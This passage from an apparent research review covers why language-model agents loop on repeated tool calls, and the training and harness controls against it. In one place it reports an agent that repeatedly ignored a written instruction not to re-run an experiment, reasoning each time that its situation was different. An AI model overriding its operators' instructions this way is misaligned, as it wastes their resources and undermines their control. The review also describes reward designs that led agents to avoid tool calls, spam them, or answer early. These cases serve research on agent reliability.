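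*PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect informed teacher may teach a student nothing. In its example, a student must write ten identical binary digits and starts by choosing each at random, so it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends it at every position. Anyone who followed this advice throughout would succeed. But the student's earlier digits reveal nothing about the last one, so given what it has written so far, the advice is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and training on it leaves the student choosing at random.

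A model trained to imitate the teacher's own answers would solve this task. It would choose its first digit at random, treat that digit as evidence of the plan, and repeat it. As in the detective story, this consistency is useful because the hidden variable is only an intention. Training that removes self-delusion can also remove this consistency.

Robert and Qader borrow a rule from robotics that a teacher can safely have extra information if the student can work it out from what the student will see later. They rank the final answer alone as the riskiest kind of extra information, but acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking. By contrast, Kaur and colleagues found that a full worked solution did more damage than the answer alone. *RAIL* (2026) supports the broader rule. In four simulated tasks, behaviour cloning, DAgger and two other methods failed when the student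 and teacher had different information, but all came close to the teacher's performance when both had the same information. DAgger's failure shows that training a student on its own mistakes doesn't always make up for missing information.

### Agents that practise recovering

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) comes closest to testing counterfactual teaching on language agents. It varies whether the student or the teacher acts in the training episodes, and which of them supplies the responses to learn from. Each trained agent then started from the same 100 flawed histories on each of three benchmarks. Agents that learned from a teacher's corrections of the student's mistakes recovered most often. Agents trained on the teacher's own episodes did better than self-trained agents when starting fresh, but no better when starting from a flawed history.

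The self-trained agents also repeated failures less than the teacher-trained ones. This fits the theory, since they had encountered their own failures in training, but it fits the unfamiliar-states explanation equally well. The experiment didn't hide a fact from the student and then reveal it, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*State-OPD* (2026) organises the teacher's feedback around the state of the environment and reports far fewer persistent loops of failed actions in ALFWorld, a household text game. *PivotOPD* (2026) found that standard on-policy distillation does not repair early, decisive mistakes, even though a few turns of guidance afterwards could often rescue the episode. Its method therefore also teaches the recovery turns, which raised one student model's success rate by 3.2% on a benchmark of real software bugs.

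The teacher can be the weak point, because the theory assumes an expert who knows what to do after any history. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the student's text became steadily less probable under the language-model teacher over an episode, however long training lasted. The paper proposes letting the teacher take some turns early in training. If that teacher knew more than the student, its turns would be evidence about θ, and the student could learn to treat its own turns as evidence too, until the teacher stopped taking turns. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that matching a teacher at every token can even reinforce repeated thoughts or actions.

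### Repetition that reinforcement learning creates

Reinforcement learning can also produce repetition. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a two-armed gambling task, two grid puzzles and a simulated shop. In the gambling task, the models at first varied their reasoning about the options, then settled into fixed phrases. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. Differences in reward between attempts shrank before performance collapsed.

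In the Echo Trap, an agent's reasoning repeats the same wording from one episode to the next as training goes on. This differs from repeating a failing action within an episode. The gambling task has only one turn, so the agent has no earlier action to mistake for evidence. The result therefore shows a risk of training an agent on the consequences of its own actions, rather than another case of self-delusion.

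A loop could survive this training, though. One of the algorithms, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. If an agent loops in all 16 attempts and scores zero each time, no attempt is above average, and the agent learns nothing about how to get out. To address this, the researchers trained only on the tasks where scores varied most. On one grid puzzle, dropping the least varied half prevented the collapse. But this filter also discards every task on which the agent always loops, so it stabilises training without teaching the agent how to escape those loops.

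Varied wording can hide a similar problem. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found models whose reasoning varied between attempts at the same task but hardly depended on the task itself. They detected this by checking whether a piece of reasoning was more probable given its own prompt than given the other prompts in the batch. This measure correlated at +0.39 with final performance, while measures of variety alone had slightly negative correlations. A model whose reasoning hardly depends on the prompt might also ignore an error message, but they didn't test that.

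### Marking who wrote what

Counterfactual teaching works without labels because the agent wrote every action in its training transcripts. But language models train on a mixture of their own text and text written by others. Ortega and colleagues argue that a symbol x the model observes and do(x), the same symbol when the model produces it as an action, should count as different symbols. A sequence of three binary symbols then has 64 possible histories instead of 8, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each. They compare marking actions this way to how the brain is thought to send its senses a copy of each movement command, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

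Chat formats seem to provide such a mark by labeling each turn as the user's, the assistant's or a tool's. The label helps only if the model wrote the assistant turns in its training data and the transcripts include the results of those turns. If people who had information the model lacks wrote all the assistant turns, the label will strengthen the delusion.

Many developers train a model first on demonstrations by people and then on its own attempts, with both under the same assistant label. The label shows the speaker's role but not whether a person or the model wrote the text. Marking the author would let the model learn the two rows of the prize-or-frog table separately. After box 2 is opened and a frog glimpsed, it would predict that an expert will open box 2 again, but would itself switch to box 1 in 70% of cases. Without the mark, a model trained on equal amounts of both kinds of data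 would switch in only 44% of cases.

That calculation assumes an ideal learner. Large models may already infer from style who wrote a turn, or learn from later training that their own turns can be wrong, in which case an extra mark would add little. To test whether a real network uses the mark, one could train two copies of a small model on the mixed records, one with the mark and one without.

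## Run-time controls and training that target repeated actions

Developers can also address repeated actions without first identifying their cause. They can make the harness block or interrupt repeats, or train the model to choose a different action. *DeLoop*, from researchers at Google and three universities, compares both approaches on the same agent.

### Loops after a shortened history

The agent is Qwen3-8B, which solves programming puzzles in an environment called CodeGym by calling small tools for up to 30 rounds. When the transcript passes 4,096 tokens, the harness keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaces everything in between with a summary that the same model writes. Many long-running agents depend on this technique, called context compression.

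With the full transcript, 29.0% of runs contained a loop (at least one call that repeated an earlier call and got the same reply), compared with 57.3% with summaries. Lowering the limit to 2,048 tokens raised the share to 64.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the share rose from 21.3% to 34.3% on the same 300 tasks when its harness summarised at 1,400 tokens.

In 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that its context still contained verbatim, which is close to the rate with the full transcript. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. So the increase comes from calls the agent could no longer read in full. If the summary omits a call altogether, the agent repeats it because it has lost track of what it did, not because of self-delusion or copying.

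Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested compression by restoring the same moment in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and letting the model MiniMax-M3 continue with either its recent steps word for word or a summary of them. With the summary, the environment rejected about 0.11 more first actions per continuation, and the agent repeated more of its earlier calls over the next few steps. A better-worded instruction for writing summaries raised the success rate from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compression. Compression mostly made success less reliable rather than impossible. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found the same in tests that included GPT-5.6 Luna.

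In the compressed runs of six models, looping runs failed more often than loop-free runs, by 17 to 36 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of its looping runs and 12% of its loop-free runs, while Qwen3-8B failed in 85% and 68%, respectively. Some of this gap is probably because the looping runs involved harder tasks. Qwen3-8B's looping runs were 10.5 actions longer on average than its loop-free runs but contained only 6.5 repeats, so they would have been longer even without the repeats.

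### Learning from the way out

In one CodeGym task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server, starting from row 3, column 0, and the tool returns the server at that position. The agent repeats the search twice and gets the same answer because it has not marked the server as visited. It later marks the server, which ends the loop.

*DeLoop* turns such episodes into training pairs. The repeated search is the rejected answer, and the preferred answer is the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call. Each pair uses the history before the repeated search as the context for both answers. A simple program can find these pairs by comparing calls and replies, without knowing whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed.

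The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Let x be the history, y⁺ the preferred action and y⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before training. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model (0.05 here). At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

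The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even if both actions become less likely. In one run, training mainly lowered the probability of the rejected call, whose log-probability fell by 92.0 nats on average, while that of the preferred action fell by 7.1. The bracket is then 84.9. Multiplying it by β gives about 4.2, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.01.

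The choice of preferred action still affects how often runs loop. When the researchers replaced the preferred action with a random action from the same history, 41.9% of runs looped. When they trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, without using the rejected ones, 37.7% looped.

### Fewer loops, but not always more solved tasks

The table gives results on CodeGym with summaries, before and after training each model on pairs from its own runs.

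| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

Compression had lowered the success rates of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about nine points each, and training recovered about seven of those points. For Qwen3-8B, ending the loops cut the number of steps by two thirds, but the model solved almost no additional tasks.

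Its choices just before a repeat help explain why. The researchers froze 250 histories at that point and took the model's most probable next action. Training cut the share of these actions that were repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%. The share that were recorded ways out of the loop did not grow (20.8% before, 19.2% after), while the share that were final answers rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The trained agent often escaped a loop by ending the task, whether or not it had found the answer.

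Finishing early did the trained agent little harm, because the untrained agent had gained little from its extra steps. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% of runs in 2.7 steps. The untrained agent also solved 30.1%, but in 13.0 steps. When a model doesn't know how to solve a puzzle, ending its loop saves steps but doesn't help it succeed.

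A low loop rate alone doesn't show that an agent works well. When trained with a higher learning rate, the agent looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it took 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks. *DeLoop* proves a general limit on how many working actions an agent can take while rarely repeating itself. Suppose that after compression, every working action has at least a 20% chance of being a repeat, given what the agent can see. An agent that averages at most 0.1 repeats per task can then take at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 working actions per task after compression. To take more working actions without repeating itself more often, it has to get better at telling repeats from new actions.

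Shorter runs don't account for the whole improvement. In runs that reached steps 5 to 9, the share of repeats in those steps fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. Adding pairs from household and command-line tasks to Qwen3-8B's training also raised its CodeGym success to 30.3%, with loops in 10.1% of runs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, the same model looped in 1.2% of runs instead of 22.4%, with the same accuracy. It did worse in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, where 83.5% of runs still looped and success fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

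### Charging for repeated calls

Reinforcement learning can penalise repeats directly. *DeLoop* trained Qwen3-8B with a reward penalty for every repeated call, after which the model looped in 15.0% of runs and solved 24.7% of tasks. When it was instead given one loop-based reward per episode, it looped in 47.3% of runs, probably because that reward did not show the model which calls were at fault.

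Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, count each repeated call twice when they total the calls in a run. They divide this total by an advance estimate of how many calls the task needs, then add a penalty for needed evidence that the agent never found. The result is u, and at their middle setting a correct answer earns 1 + 0.5 tanh(1 − u). Suppose a task is estimated to need five calls, and the agent finds all the evidence and answers correctly but makes eight calls, three of them repeats. Then u = (8 + 3)/5 = 2.2 and the reward is about 0.58. With five calls and no repeats, the reward would have been 1.

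They trained Qwen3.5-9B this way and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Before training, 17.6% of runs ended in a string of repeated calls, and 15.6% hit the limit of 20 calls. After training, 1.4% hit the limit when the prompt asked for low effort, and 3.4% did when it asked for high effort. The success rate was 40.2% before training, compared with 39.8% at low effort and 43.8% at high effort afterwards.

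Penalizing tool calls can also teach an agent not to act. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with an earlier efficiency reward, it made an average of 0.01 calls per run. Rewarding calls without penalizing extra ones has the opposite effect. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a chemistry agent with a reward for the right calls and no penalty for others. The agent made 18.3 calls per question when it needed about three. Half of the calls were to tools it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it ran out of calls before answering. A reward that also counted the share of calls that were correct eliminated the problem. The reward caused this repetition, so we don't need a false belief to explain it.

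### Stopping a loop from outside

The simplest run-time control is a step limit. Hou and colleagues note that LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, comes with a warning that disabling its limit may cause infinite loops. In tests by Ye and colleagues, runs that hit the limit accounted for 38% of the untrained model's calls, and almost all of these runs ended in a wrong answer.

Ending a run at its first repeat would be too strict because it would stop runs that would otherwise succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved the task in 52% of its looping runs.

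*DeLoop* tested several other controls on the untrained Qwen3-8B with summaries. Three act only when a detector flags the agent as stuck.

| Control | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Block duplicate calls | 5.7% (46.7% counting blocked calls) | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Ask the model to criticise its work when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
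| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Sample at temperature 0.7 instead of 0 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |

The first column is unfair to the controls that wait until the agent is stuck. A run counts as looping after one repeat, and a control that waits for repeats cannot prevent the first one. But the self-criticism and the reminder barely changed the number of steps or the success rate either, so they evidently did not get many agents moving again. (With one run of 300 tasks per control, differences of two or three points in success could be chance.)

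A reminder worked much better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs DNA-sequencing analyses. Its harness detected repeated tool calls and told the model to write its summary, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. That agent repeated calls because it did not recognise that its task was complete, so it needed an instruction to stop. A reminder doesn't give an agent stuck in the middle of a puzzle the better next move it needs.

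Blocking prevents nearly all repeated calls from running, but the model still generates them. Qwen3-8B proposed an already executed call in 69.8% of tasks without the blocker, 71.3% with it, and 13.6% after training on loop pairs. The blocker therefore hides the tendency to repeat, and it doesn't save computation because the model still writes out every blocked call.

This blocker also returns the old result instead of a new one. An agent waiting for a program to build would get "running" from every later status check, even after the build had finished. A blocker needs an exception for calls whose results can change.

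### Lists of what the agent has tried

Compression may make agents forget what they have tried, so *DeLoop* tested summaries that include a record of past actions. These records did not reliably reduce looping in the untrained model. With ordinary summaries, 57.3% of runs looped, compared with 62.7% with a ledger of tried actions and 52.0% with a trace of every executed call. After training that included pairs from other tasks, 11.3% of runs with the ledger looped.

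Written warnings can also fail to stop an agent from repeating an action. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments with a file of instructions. The file included a warning that training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, causes overfitting, and an instruction not to test this again. The agent tested it at least six times, reasoning that the situation was different this time.

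*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found that agents solving visual puzzles on a screen returned to the same dead end at least as often with the full history as with no history. All 24 summaries of failed attempts attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, such as a click that did not register. None identified the real cause, that the agent had used up the puzzle's free holes. In the noisy prize-or-frog problem, a deluded agent makes a similar mistake when it sees something like a frog and concludes that the glimpse misled it. But an agent can misdiagnose a failure without treating its own action as evidence, so the summaries alone don't establish self-delusion.

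### When a record prevents repeats

Two experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on whether an agent should see its past actions. *DeLoop* rebuilt 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before Qwen3-8B's next choice. The model repeated its latest completed call in 3.3% of samples when the history included that call and its reply, and in 48.8% when the researchers removed them. In Gumaan's scripted tests, however, adding the record of a failed call made the same call more likely.

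Much of the difference comes from whether the model or a script produced the failed calls. Qwen3-8B had chosen the call itself, so without a record of the failure it was likely to choose it again. Gumaan's script supplied faulty calls that the models would almost never have written, so keeping a record of those calls could hardly make them rarer. When his half-billion-parameter model chose its own calls, deleting the failed ones increased repeats, as in *DeLoop*.

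Whether the call succeeded also matters. A search that has returned its answer is finished, but a failed call leaves the goal unmet, and the correct call often looks much like the failed one. In *DeLoop*'s partial comparison, the record cut repeats from 53.3% to 16.5% at points where the agent had looped, but only from 64.8% to 51.7% at points where the same call had returned different results before, so that another try was reasonable.

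The remaining difference is model size. Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and copying weakened as models grew. Qwen3-8B shows little sign of copying. The chance that it made a call was 74% both when it was told that it had proposed the call but not run it and when the call wasn't mentioned. In another test, the researchers replaced the record of a call with the value it had returned, without saying that the agent had made the call. Removing the record should have reduced repeats if copying were strong, but they rose slightly, from 15.3% to 18.9%.

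These results don't count against self-delusion, because a deluded agent imitates experts, and an expert wouldn't repeat a finished search either.

One experiment could settle the disagreement. It would give the same tasks to models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters and vary three things independently:

- whether the model or a script chose the call
- whether the call succeeded or failed
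- whether the transcript kept, paraphrased or omitted it

The scripted calls should start out about as probable as the model's own calls. The researchers would measure both the probability of the exact text and the action the model takes next. The most informative case is a large model's own failed call. If keeping the record of that call makes repeats less likely in large models but not in small ones, model size explains the conflicting results. If keeping the record makes repeats more likely at every size, but only after failed calls, the call's outcome explains them.

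### What training changes in the agent

Training on loop pairs teaches the model to consult its record and also makes it less inclined to propose calls that it would loop on. When *DeLoop* deleted the record of a call the agent had looped on, the trained Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 20.7% of samples, compared with 53.3% for the untrained model. Neither model could see that it had already made the call, so consulting the record can't explain the difference.

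The drawback of this reluctance is that training also lowered the chance of making the call for the first time, from 73.7% to 61.4%, and of repeating it when a retry was reasonable, from 51.7% to 36.1%. Useless repeats fell much more, so the share of repeated calls that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%. Near-duplicate calls also fell, from 34.3% of actions to 19.0%, so the agent was not simply rewording its repeats.

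None of these measurements shows whether the model's beliefs changed. A model can learn to stop repeating a call once the reply comes back unchanged, while still believing its original guess was right. Asking the model to predict the result before each call, with and without the training, would test this.

The training pairs also leave out the most serious loops, those that last until the episode ends, because each pair needs a later action that breaks the loop. The agent can learn to avoid these loops only if they begin in much the same way as the ones it escaped.
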